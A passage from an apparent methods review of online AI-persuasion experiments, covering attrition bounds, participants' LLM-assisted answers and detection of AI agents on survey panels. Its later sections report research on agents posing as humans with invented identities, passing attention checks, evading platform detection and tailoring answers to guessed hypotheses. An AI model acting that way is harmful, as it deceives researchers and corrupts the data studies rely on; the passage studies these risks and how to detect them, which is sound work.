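The safest time to remove careless people is before random assignment, when the treatment can't yet have affected anyone. The levers study did this with its writing test. The result then describes only people who pass such tests, and some of them may lose concentration later or may have passed with a language model's help. Checks can also wrongly flag people who are paying attention. Douglas and colleagues mention a survey that used the statement "All my friends are aliens" to catch careless people. One respondent pointed out that everyone is an alien if there is life elsewhere.

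After random assignment, researchers can use an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in their assigned group whether or not they read or finished the conversation. This keeps the groups comparable but makes the estimated effect smaller. The smaller estimate is often more useful for judging a chatbot that people are free to ignore.

An intention-to-treat analysis still needs a final answer from every participant. Researchers can reduce missing answers by letting people leave the conversation without leaving the study, as the levers study did. For those who leave the study, researchers must assume something, such as that their ratings did not change.

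An attrition test compares dropout rates between the groups, then compares the first ratings of the people who remain. It takes almost no extra work but misses small differences. With 1,000 people per group and about 5% dropping out, the 95% margin of error on the difference in dropout rates is about 1.9 percentage points. As with follow-up surveys, equal dropout rates don't guarantee that the remaining groups are comparable.

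Bounds show how wrong the result could be. The most cautious version fills in the missing answers with the most extreme values possible. Suppose that 3% of each group are missing, and the people who remain average 60 in the AI group and 50 in the control group. To find the lowest possible effect, researchers give the missing AI participants 0 and the missing control participants 100:

lowest effect = (0.97 × 60 + 0.03 × 0) − (0.97 × 50 + 0.03 × 100) = 58.2 − 51.5 = 6.7

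Swapping the extremes gives a highest effect of 12.7. On a 0 to 100 scale, the width of the range in points equals the sum of the two groups' missing percentages. Here it is 6 points, but with 30% missing from each group it would be 60, which is too wide to be useful.

Lee bounds give a narrower range by assuming that the treatment can only push people out of the study, never keep them in. Suppose that 95% of the control group finish but only 90% of the AI group do. Under this assumption, about 5.3% of the control group's finishers would have quit if they had talked to the chatbot. Nobody knows who they are, so researchers calculate the effect without the highest 5.3% of the control group's ratings, then without the lowest 5.3% instead. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, each removal shifts the control average by about 2.8 points, and a 10-point effect has bounds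 of 7.2 and 12.8. These bounds apply only to people who would finish the study in either group, and they fail if the chatbot drives some people away while keeping others who would have left.

Researchers can also try to prevent careless answers. *Are We The Baddies?* argues that researchers may be getting the data they deserve, and recommends adequate pay to show participants that their answers matter. Higher pay means fewer participants for the same budget, but careless participants also waste money. Douglas and colleagues paid people the same amount on MTurk and Prolific, but each usable respondent cost more than twice as much on MTurk.

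## Participants who use language models to write their answers

Researchers can often spot a careless participant by a one-word or irrelevant comment, but they lose that sign if the participant pastes in a fluent paragraph from ChatGPT. LLM-assisted answering, in which a person uses a language model to write or choose some answers, is a particular concern in studies of AI persuasion because participants write so much. In the levers study, for example, people explained their views, held a conversation and then explained any change.

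*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) divides the influence of LLMs on online studies into partial mediation, full delegation and spillover. In partial mediation, participants use a model for some of the work, from translating instructions to writing whole replies. In full delegation, an AI agent completes the study alone. In spillover, which can happen without any model in the study, people behave differently because they expect AI to be involved or because using it elsewhere has changed their habits.

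### Why the prevalence figures disagree

Published figures for LLM use range from under 2% to 84%, largely because researchers counted different things. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) asked people whether they used LLMs. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had people summarise scientific abstracts, then used a classifier to estimate how many of the summaries came from a model. Rilla and colleagues counted copying and pasting. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the keys each person pressed with the text they submitted.

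In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy. They suspected participants of using an LLM if they copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted at least as many times as there were open-ended questions, or admitted using one. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for typing that was too fast, too uniform or too sparse to be human.

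| Researchers | Sample | Figure | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific, 2024 | 34% | People who said they had used an LLM on open-ended survey questions |
| Earlier study by part of Veselovsky's team | MTurk, 2023 | 33–46% | Workers who probably used an LLM to write a summary |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, 2023 | 33–35% | Summaries that probably came from an LLM |
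| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific pilot | 45% | People who copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, May to July 2025 | About 9% | People whose keystrokes did not account for their text |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July and August 2025 | 8% | Suspicious copying and pasting, or admitted use |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, July and August 2025 | 83.7% | The same |
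| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Prolific | 1.5% | Typing or pasting that looked automated |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37% | The same |

The 34% is a share of people, not of answers. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the roughly 800 participants said they sometimes used AI for help with writing, and fewer than 10% said they used it very frequently. If, to use invented rates, the first group used it for one answer in ten and the second for half their answers, about 7% of all answers would involve an LLM. The self-reported 34% is therefore compatible with the much lower figures from 2025.

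Veselovsky and colleagues chose the summarising task because it is laborious for people and easy for LLMs, so it was close to a worst case. The figures also date from 2023, and both the models and people's habits have changed since.

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of participants copied or pasted, which suggests possible LLM use. The preprint's introduction made a stronger claim, describing the responses as "evidently LLM-mediated". The 45% is an upper limit, because some people copy a term to look it up or paste a sentence they wrote themselves. In Xu and Malkin's study, 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, but only 23% met the stricter criteria.

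The two Prolific estimates from mid-2025 agree well, but Xu and Malkin's 8% is 4 people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The 9% comes from 928 people in three studies and is more precise, but it may include other kinds of outside help, because researchers can't tell from keystrokes where pasted text came from. The preprint of *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* called these responses "AI-assisted", while the published version allows for "other forms of outsourced responding". The 1.5% is lower partly because Zhang, Walatka and colleagues designed their tests to catch AI agents. They warn that the tests may miss people who use an LLM to help with their own answers.

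About 41% of participants in Xu and Malkin's MTurk sample also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none in the Prolific sample. This may mean that they were working together. The MTurk figures mainly cast doubt on studies that recruited through MTurk.

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed LLM use in their data. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in part of the survey itself.

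These rates may not apply to a persuasion study. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts text-rich tasks at the highest risk, and asking participants to explain their opinions is such a task. But a reply such as "I'm not sure about that" takes less effort to type than to generate, so people may use LLMs less in the chat itself.

### A second model in the conversation

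LLM-assisted answering can harm the conversation, the ratings afterwards or both. The table gives the likely direction of the error.

| What the participant's model does | What it harms | Measured persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Polishes the person's own wording | The conversation, slightly | Little change |
| Writes the chat replies, while the person reads and rates | The conversation | Probably too small |
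| Writes the chat replies, while the person clicks through | The conversation and the ratings | Too small |
| Reads the chat and chooses the ratings | The ratings | Too large if it adopts the chatbot's position, too small if it keeps to its first answer |

When a participant pastes the chatbot's messages into another model and pastes that model's replies back, the chatbot answers objections that the participant may not hold and does not address the participant's real doubts. A participant who reads the exchange can still be persuaded by it, and any movement of the slider is then a real change of opinion. If 9% of the AI group took part in this way and moved by 4 points while everyone else moved by 10, the group's average change would fall from 10 points to about 9.5.

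The conversation could also become more persuasive. A model may draw out more information by asking better questions than the participant would have, and the levers study found that conversations with more checkable claims tended to persuade more. The participant's model might also concede politely, so the participant reads an exchange in which their own side gives in.

LLM-written answers threaten analyses of transcripts more than estimates of the average effect. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected LLM answers to an open-ended question had a median length of 31 words and covered four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the others. The suspected answers also resembled each other more. Researchers who read such replies in a chat could conclude that participants were better informed and more alike than they were. Training a persuasive system on these chats could also fit it partly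 to language models instead of people. This would apply to the levers study's reward model if any replies in its training conversations were machine-written.

In a contest between AI and human persuaders, the humans might use an LLM too. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, ordinary Prolific members moved opinion by 4.7 points and the AI moved it by 12.9. If 9% of the members' conversations had secretly relied on a model as persuasive as the AI, the members' unaided effect would have been (4.7 − 0.09 × 12.9) / 0.91 = 3.9 points, and the AI's lead over them would have been 9.0 points instead of the reported 8.2.

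### Harm to the ratings

People who use an LLM for written answers may still choose the other answers themselves, and do so carelessly. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question that tested whether people had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67% of suspected LLM users did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin's explanation is that these people used a model for the open-ended questions and clicked through the rest. The comparison is partly between platforms, because 41 of the 46 suspected users were on MTurk. But in the keystroke study, Prolific participants who submitted outsourced text also gave less consistent answers on questionnaire scales.

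*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports simulations in which undetected cheating by 9% of participants reduced effect sizes by 10% and raised the required sample size by up to 30%. The 10% reduction is about what would happen if the cheating participants showed no effect. The required sample size grows faster because it is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. An effect 10% smaller needs 1 / 0.9² = 1.23 times as many participants, and one 12% smaller needs about 1.3 times as many.

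If the same 10% loss applied to the levers study, its average effect of 9.4 points would have been 10.4 in a sample without model-generated answers. But the simulations did not include a persuasive conversation. In such a conversation, a participant's language model could adopt the chatbot's position and choose ratings that reflect it, which could raise the estimate instead.

Suspected LLM users answered six of the nine opinion and experience questions in Xu and Malkin's survey differently from other participants. For example, they reported being more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether these answers came from models or from random clicking. In a persuasion experiment, a constant difference like this would cancel out when comparing the two groups if LLM use were equally common in both and the conversation didn't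 change the difference.

The AI and control groups are unlikely to use language models equally when only the AI group has a long chat to write. People who opened a chatbot in another tab for the conversation may keep using it for the final questions. This matters most for tests of knowledge, because participants in the keystroke study who submitted outsourced text outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If such help raised the quiz scores of 9% of the AI group by that much, and nobody in the control group used it, the AI group's average would rise by 0.135 standard deviations even if nobody had learned anything from the conversation.

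Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared LLM-generated answers with answers that people wrote before ChatGPT's release. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. An experiment that uses written answers to test whether a chatbot reduces hostility could therefore miss a real effect if LLMs had already softened the wording in both groups, or find a false effect if only the chatbot group used LLMs to write their answers.

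LLM use can also distort comparisons between groups. Zulkey reports that it was more common among men, Black participants, Republicans, graduates and newcomers to Prolific. If Republicans seem harder to persuade in a study, this may be because more of them had a model write their side of the conversation.

### People who expect AI in the study

In anticipatory spillover, one of three forms of spillover that Rilla and colleagues describe, people react to AI that they expect to encounter in the study. When a study compares AI and human persuaders, participants may suspect that a human persuader is a chatbot and trust the arguments less. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot persuaded equally well whether it identified itself as an AI or a human, so suspicion alone may have little effect. Participants who think that bots supply many of the answers might also make less effort, which would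 shrink the measured persuasive effect.

Residual spillover is the effect of earlier AI use on how people write without it. They may pick up chatbots' phrasing, or deliberately avoid it so that their writing isn't mistaken for a chatbot's. Both habits make it harder to recognise LLM use from style.

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* describes two experiments that suggest a short conversation with an AI can affect how participants respond afterwards. The 1,261 Prolific participants spent two and a half minutes writing a funny photo caption with GPT-4. Some were told that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. Afterwards, those who thought they had worked with an AI gave harsher ratings to a caption supposedly written by another participant, but they were no more likely than the others to suspect that this participant was a bot.

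A similar reaction could bias a persuasion study that asks people to judge others, such as benefit claimants. If the control group has no conversation, only the AI group would become harsher. This would increase the measured effect of a chatbot arguing against higher benefits and reduce the measured effect of one arguing for them. Giving the control group a neutral conversation with an AI should remove most of this bias.

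As LLM use becomes normal at work and in education, participants may see less wrong with using LLMs in a survey, even when researchers forbid it. This normative spillover could make prevalence estimates out of date even if the technology stayed the same.

### Asking people not to use AI

In a second experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues tested requests and obstacles together. They randomly assigned 720 people to nine conditions, each pairing a type of request (none, indirect or direct) with ordinary text, text shown as an image, or disabled copying and pasting. A direct request combined with an image reduced estimated LLM use from 27.6% to 15.9%. The indirect request, to summarise "in your own words", had no detectable effect.

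Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* gives smaller figures from the same paper, with LLM use falling from 10.9% to 7.1% after explicit instructions. It doesn't specify which measure of LLM use these figures come from. Veselovsky and colleagues used a classifier, self-reports and a set of stricter signs of LLM use.

The direct request also lowered quality, reducing the summaries' retention of essential keywords by 5.8%. The result was similar among only the summaries that the classifier judged to be human. The researchers suspect that people avoided reusing the original wording after being told not to use an LLM. If so, the request changed the behaviour of honest participants too.

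Xu and Malkin showed participants a page explaining that the researchers wanted real people's opinions and asking them to agree not to use AI. On Prolific, suspected AI use then fell from 4 people in 50 to none, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study would need about 550 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4%.

Instructions against using AI need careful wording in a persuasion study, because the study asks participants to talk with one AI and forbids them to use others. "Do not use AI tools" could confuse participants about whether they may take part in the chat. Velutharambath and colleagues note that warnings can also give participants the idea of using an LLM. A request that describes AI as unreliable could make participants distrust the persuasive chatbot and so weaken its effect, and giving the control group the same request would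 not correct for this. Asking for participants' own views without criticising AI avoids creating that distrust.

### Blocking and detecting pasted text

Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 MTurk workers and still suspected at least 27.5% of using an LLM, compared with 83.7% without the block. The fall is hard to interpret because the block removed the main evidence the researchers had used to detect LLM use. Of the 51 workers, 29.4% gave low-quality answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies. In addition, 13.7% of responses had no keystroke data, possibly because participants had switched off the survey's tracking code.

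In their main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting and added bot tests and a hidden instruction. The share of participants who tried to copy or paste was 4.7%, compared with 45% in the pilot, but the difference cannot be credited to the block alone because the measures were used together. A few participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

Keystroke logging records pasting but doesn't prevent it. Someone who submits 300 characters after pressing 12 keys did not type the answer in the ordinary way. Dictation software can leave the same trace, so not every mismatch is cheating. Logging also fails to detect people who retype a model's answer. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people do this, because it saves no time, but it would still save them the effort of thinking.

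Other common signals work less well:

- **Completion time.** Of the 44 researchers who had noticed LLM use in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 64% treated unusually fast answers as a sign. But suspected users in Xu and Malkin's study took longer, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference wasn't significant. In Veselovsky and colleagues' task, people who admitted LLM use were 22% faster.
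- **Switching tabs.** Frequent switching correctly classified 79.9% of Xu and Malkin's participants. Assuming that nobody used an LLM would have been right for 76.9%.
- **Self-reports.** Only 11 of the 31 people whom Veselovsky and colleagues caught with their strictest signs admitted using an LLM. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants did, although five met the other criteria.
- **Odd questions.** Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users in Xu and Malkin's study named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153. People more often chose a friend or relative. Such differences will change with each new model.

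Prolific offers automatic "authenticity checks", which look for behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs during free-text questions. They do not analyse the wording of the answers. The company reports 98.7% precision for its LLM check, meaning that 98.7% of the responses it flagged in testing involved an LLM. The figure doesn't show how many LLM users the check missed.

Precision also falls when LLM use is rarer than it was in the test. Suppose half the test responses involved an LLM, and the check caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging about 1.2% of the honest responses. Its precision would be about 99% in the test but about 88% in a sample where 9% use an LLM, so roughly one flagged person in eight in that sample would be honest.

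Outside researchers have had little opportunity to verify such claims. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded test in which a separate check for AI agents made no errors on 249 surveys. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that the company had not made its tool available to outsiders. The test also did not measure how well Prolific detects people who use LLMs for some answers.

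### The risk of excluding LLM users

More than half of the 44 researchers who had noticed LLM use in their data excluded the suspect responses. In a persuasion study, excluding them can introduce post-treatment bias, because the conversation gives participants in the AI group more chances to be caught using an LLM.

In a hypothetical example, 9% of people would use an LLM in any long chat. They would rate a policy at 40, and everyone else would rate it at 50. The chatbot changes nobody's mind. If researchers exclude everyone who pastes text into the chat, the AI group's average is 50. The control group had no chat, so the researchers exclude nobody from it, and its average is 0.91 × 50 + 0.09 × 40 = 49.1. The researchers would wrongly report an effect of 0.9 points.

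The checks can also flag careful participants, because someone who leaves the chat to look up one of the chatbot's claims and then pastes in what they found behaves much like an LLM user. Prolific warns researchers not to use its LLM check when participants need to look up information. People who verify claims are probably harder to persuade with false ones, so excluding them would make the chatbot look more persuasive than it is.

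Researchers can reduce the bias by logging keystrokes during a writing task before random assignment and excluding participants based only on that evidence. If they suspect LLM use later in the study, they can report the effect with and without those participants.

### When AI help is part of forming an opinion

Some answers written with an LLM still express the participant's own view. Zulkey reports that the most common reason people gave for using an LLM was needing help to express their thoughts. Janet Xu, one of the researchers she interviewed, distinguishes people who use an LLM to sharpen an opinion they already hold from people who borrow a general description of what others think. Only the second use replaces the participant's view, so the share of LLM-assisted answers can be much higher than the share that are contaminated. Xu and Malkin's method, like most others, cannot distinguish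 the two uses.

Rilla and colleagues ask when AI assistance stops being pollution and becomes part of the "ecological baseline", the ordinary conditions in which people think. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* recommends that researchers specify which "target cognitive system" they want to study. In a persuasion experiment, that system could be a person alone or a person who can consult an AI assistant.

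Suppose a chatbot argues that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and a participant asks their usual assistant whether this is true before giving a final rating. This second opinion interferes with the treatment if researchers want to measure the chatbot's effect on unaided people. But if they want to predict what would happen among people who routinely check claims with an assistant, the second opinion is part of the effect they should measure, and blocking it could make the chatbot seem more persuasive than it would be in practice. The assistant might also repeat the chatbot's argument and increase its effect.

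By contrast, a participant who tells a model to fill in the rating so that they can collect the fee isn't expressing their own opinion, however common LLM use becomes.

Researchers could study persuasion with and without an assistant by randomly allowing half of the AI group and half of the control group to consult one within the survey. If the persuasive chatbot moved people by 10 points without the assistant and by 6 with it, the first figure would estimate its effect on people who have no assistant, and the second its effect on people who can consult one. Researchers could also record the requests to see whether participants asked the assistant to check a claim or to answer for them.

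## AI agents that complete whole studies

An autonomous survey agent is an AI system that completes a whole study in place of a person. None of its answers reflect a human opinion, so all of them contaminate the data, whereas a participant who copies a chatbot's wording may still choose their own ratings. How much agents distort a persuasion estimate depends on how many are in the sample and how the persuasive message affects their answers.

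### What Westwood's agent could do

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent around OpenAI's o4-mini and gave it a new invented identity for each run. The agent took each of 20 attention checks 300 times and made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

This figure measures the quality of the agent's answers more than its ability to get into a panel. To collect data faster, Westwood had the model generate most of its answers directly, without the software that enters them into a live survey, although he also documented a complete run. Other agents have done worse. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, describes a test by his employer, Prolific, in which five agents passed 68% of attention checks, compared with 86% for 125 highly rated human participants. One agent, which Prolific had built, accounted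 for most of the agents' failures.

Deleting everyone who fails an attention check can increase the share of agents in a sample. Suppose that 5% of respondents are agents that always pass, and that 30% of the people fail. For every 100 respondents, deletion leaves 5 agents and 66.5 people, so the agents' share rises to 7%.

### Agents that confirm the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson had repeated an experiment on whether people are less willing to attack a country if it is a democracy. Westwood also had the agent take part in this experiment, and afterwards the agent guessed the purpose of the study.

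| Respondents | Support for striking a non-democracy | Support for striking a democracy | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood's agent | 57% | 23% | 34 |
| People in Mummolo and Peterson's replication | 50% | 41% | 9 |

The agent guessed the hypothesis in 85% of trials about a democracy and 96% of trials about a non-democracy. Its treatment effect was 22.2 points larger than the original study's and 24.4 points larger than the replication's. Calculated roughly from the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the 24.4-point difference is about 16 to 32 points. In an experiment on attitudes to welfare, the agent's effect was only 3 points larger than the human one.

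Westwood interprets the results as a machine version of demand effects, in which the agent infers what the researcher expects and conforms to it. The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete because he didn't vary whether the agent could work out the hypothesis. The model may have learned the finding from its training data, since the original experiment dates from 2013 and is well known. Or its answers may reflect an exaggerated picture of how Americans see democracies. In a Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that AI-generated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to give some answers almost unanimously.

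The error in the strike experiment is the same whatever its cause, but the cause affects what to expect in other studies. A model that recalls published findings would have no result to recall for a new persuasion study, whereas a model that guesses hypotheses could do so in any study with a fairly obvious purpose.

### What a few agents do to a mixed sample

If agents are equally common in the treatment and control groups, the error in the measured effect is their share of the sample multiplied by the difference between the treatment's effect on agents and its effect on people. The table applies this formula to Westwood's results.

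| Share of agents | Error in points if the excess is 24.4 | If the excess is 22.2 | If the excess is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 16% | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

An error of 2.4 points would exaggerate a 9-point effect without changing the conclusion that the message worked, but it could make an ineffective message look modestly persuasive. *L'allarme* (2026), a report by the Italian news agency AGI on a comment in *Nature*, describes a warning that contamination of 3% to 7% can invalidate conclusions about small effects. With an excess of 24.4 points, contamination in that range would add 0.7 to 1.7 points. The upper figure is close to the 1.9-point effect that remained months after the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human experts.

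### Why persuasion studies may turn out differently

Westwood's experiments did not include a persuasive conversation, so it is unknown how large an agent's excess would be in an AI persuasion study. It could be large, because the hypothesis of such a study is much easier to guess than the hypothesis of the strike experiment.

But an agent could also show no effect at all. Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025), in *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, ran OpenAI's agent Operator through a survey 100 times. When their instructions included a demographic profile, Operator gave matching answers to questions about its age and income at different points in the survey in every run. An agent that keeps to a profile this closely might repeat its first rating after the conversation, however good the chatbot's arguments were. Without a profile, Operator's two answers about age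 matched in only 28% of runs. Such an agent might change its ratings for no reason, adding noise.

Operator also tended to give typical answers. Three famous postcodes, including 90210 in Beverly Hills, made up more than 80% of those it gave. If agents give the most typical rating of a policy in both the AI group and the control group, they contribute an effect of zero to the study's estimate.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) replaced participants with language models in an experiment on political headlines, in which some respondents received an AI's assessment of each headline's credibility. The models' answers could show whether an effect existed and its direction, but did not reliably show its size or how much it varied between groups.

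Agents that react too strongly and agents that don't react could cancel each other out. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 9.4 points, as in the levers study. If it moves 28% of agents by 33.8 points, which is 24.4 more than it moves people, and doesn't move the rest, the agents' average effect is also about 9.4 points and the estimate is correct by luck. Agents would still distort any analysis of who is easiest to persuade. For example, Smith's finding suggests that they could make the difference between Democrats and Republicans look larger than it is.

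### Two estimates of how common agents are

Two preprints from 2026 give very different impressions of how many agents take part in online studies. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms, in 13 conditions, for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, whose typing tests flagged far more people on MTurk than on Prolific, used a wider set of AI tests on seven platforms for *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*.

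| | Gordon and colleagues | Chen, Urminsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | An automated check of the respondent's software environment, plus six behavioural signs | A series of tests validated on verified humans and three AI agents |
| Share flagged | 11% to 16% on MTurk, 1% or less elsewhere | 6% to 41%, depending on the platform |
| Humans wrongly flagged in validation | None | 2.4% of people tested in person |

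Gordon and colleagues concluded that even the MTurk responses probably came from older, scripted bots. Retraction Watch quotes Gordon as saying that the flagged responses were low in consistency, comprehension and honesty. When the team ran language-model agents through the same survey, the agents did better than people on nearly every measure. This is good evidence about the responses the check caught, but it doesn't rule out capable agents that the check missed.

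Among human respondents, the study found that direct panels produced better data than hybrid platforms, which did better than marketplaces. These differences were several times larger than the effects of agents or of people using language models.

### How the tests could produce the gap

Part of the gap may exist because the tests detect different things. A check of the software environment looks for signs that a program is operating the browser, so it would normally pass a person who copies answers from ChatGPT in another window. A test based on how someone types or answers may flag that person. The 6% to 41% of respondents who failed AI tests may therefore include people who used AI for help or behaved unusually.

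Within one study, by Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, the share of participants flagged also depended on the test. A typing test alone flagged 1.5% of a Prolific sample, while the full set of tests flagged at least 6% on every platform. If those platforms included Prolific, the full set flagged at least four times the share there that the typing test did.

When agents are rare, false alarms can greatly inflate estimates of how common they are. In Gordon's validation test, a set of visual illusions caught every agent but also flagged 29% of the humans. A researcher who used only those illusions would report that nearly 30% of participants were agents in a sample that had none. Tracking mouse movements flagged 4% of the humans, and the risk score in the survey software Qualtrics flagged about 7%.

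If a test catches every agent, researchers can correct for false alarms with

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

For the lowest platform in Chen, Urminsky and colleagues' study, this correction gives a true share of (0.06 − 0.024) / 0.976, or 3.7%. People at home may be distracted or use dictation software, which could make them harder to recognise as human than people tested in person, so false alarms may be more common among panel members. If their false-alarm rate were 5%, the true share would be about 1%, which matches Gordon and colleagues' result. The same correction barely changes the worst platform's 41%, so false alarms at these rates cannot explain that figure. That platform may have been MTurk, where the typing test alone flagged 37%.

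The low figures could also be underestimates, because the checks may miss some agents. Prolific's environment check caught all 125 agent runs in validation, but those runs came from only five agents. If it catches half of the agents that take part in studies, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of about 2%. Prolific's study also used participants with high approval ratings, according to Retraction Watch, and studies that recruit more widely could contain more agents.

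### Completing one survey and surviving on a panel

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood's paper and others like it conflate three things: people who use language models for help, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain a panel account and take part repeatedly without human help. The third is much harder to run. Platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep records of members' identities, devices and past behaviour, so passing a single survey doesn't show that an agent could maintain an account there. They argue that Westwood demonstrated a capability but never tested its deployment.

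Westwood's paper gives this objection some support. As evidence that AI fraud is already taking place, it cites the survey in which about a third of Prolific participants said they had used AI on written answers, but these were people using AI for help, not agents completing whole studies. Westwood also writes that he is not claiming AI respondents dominate online panels, and he notes that anyone who wanted to bias a poll would have to obtain accounts and be selected for the sample. The two sides disagree less about how common agents are now than the phrase "existential threat" suggests.

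According to Westwood's paper, the code for generating the agent's answers and repeating the analyses is public, and he withheld only the scripts that submit answers to a live survey, to prevent misuse. Other researchers can check the attention-check and strike results, but they can't reproduce the complete agent from the public files. The letter is therefore only partly right when it also says that he withheld his code and that nobody can validate his central claims.

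Rothschild and colleagues make a similar complaint about a later letter in which Westwood and Samuel Frederick claimed that contamination was real and substantial. They say the letter included no questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis code, and no sign that Westwood and Frederick had tried the usual measures against AI use before reporting how many responses they flagged.

### Who has a stake in the answer

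The critics have commercial ties to Prolific. Gordon works for the company and Rothschild used to advise it, as they disclose in their letter. Both also worked on the prevalence study, which Prolific funded. Two of its authors are Prolific employees and a third is a past adviser. The rest are academics who told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them for their work. Westwood is at Dartmouth College and lists no survey platform among his affiliations. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the critics' letter in May 2026, and they then posted it unchanged.

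Westwood, who had declined an invitation to join the prevalence study, objected to Prolific's financial stake in the result and to its closed detection tool. Prolific did use the findings commercially. Its chief executive cites the study in an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), to argue that the threat is for now "more hypothetical than empirical". The letter also promotes direct panels, the kind Prolific runs, as costing $8.26 per good respondent, compared with $74.43 on marketplaces. However, the study found almost no agents on competing platforms either, so the result does not favour Prolific alone.

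Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* also promises researchers twice their money back for any agent that its checks "miss", but under the detailed terms the company gives credit for submissions that its own check flags. A researcher would therefore get nothing for an agent that the check didn't flag, and Prolific pays more if the check flags more people. These terms don't show that the check is inaccurate, but they are a good reason for outsiders to test it. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* notes that nobody has independently validated platforms' countermeasures against agents designed to defeat them.

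*The Bot Olympics* (Paris, 2026), a presentation for the panel company CloudResearch, announces a contest to test tools that detect AI agents. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology will mix 500 people with 500 runs of each competing agent. The companies that enter detection tools will not know which participants are human, and wrongly flagging a person will count as much as missing an agent. CloudResearch also sells detection tools, so the independence of the judges will matter.

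### Mistaking unusual people for agents

A separate exchange shows how easily researchers can mistake human behaviour for a sign of AI. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suggested that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets. Their evidence was patterns in response times, including how the time on one trial related to the time on the next.

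In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalysed the data alongside results from a similar task that people had done offline, and concluded that the suspicion was unfounded. He added that building a bot for one particular task would not be worth the money.

Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that the signs they identified could not establish that bots were present. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they nevertheless maintained their warning, supporting it with videos of bots performing three typical behavioural tasks. They created these bots through prompting alone, which weakens Chetverikov's argument about cost. Their dataset is therefore not evidence that agents have entered Prolific, but the videos add to the evidence that agents could do its tasks.

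*A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* documents some of the other irregularities reported on Prolific and argues for analysing internet addresses, because researchers have few other ways to verify who takes part. An odd address can indicate an agent, but it can also indicate a shared connection or a person hiding their location.

### Cheaper agents and newer evidence

The newest work suggests that the low estimates may soon be out of date. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agents through the same survey 40 times each. Three used freely available models on the researchers' own computer and cost nothing beyond electricity. The others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. The researchers had paid human participants £0.75 each.

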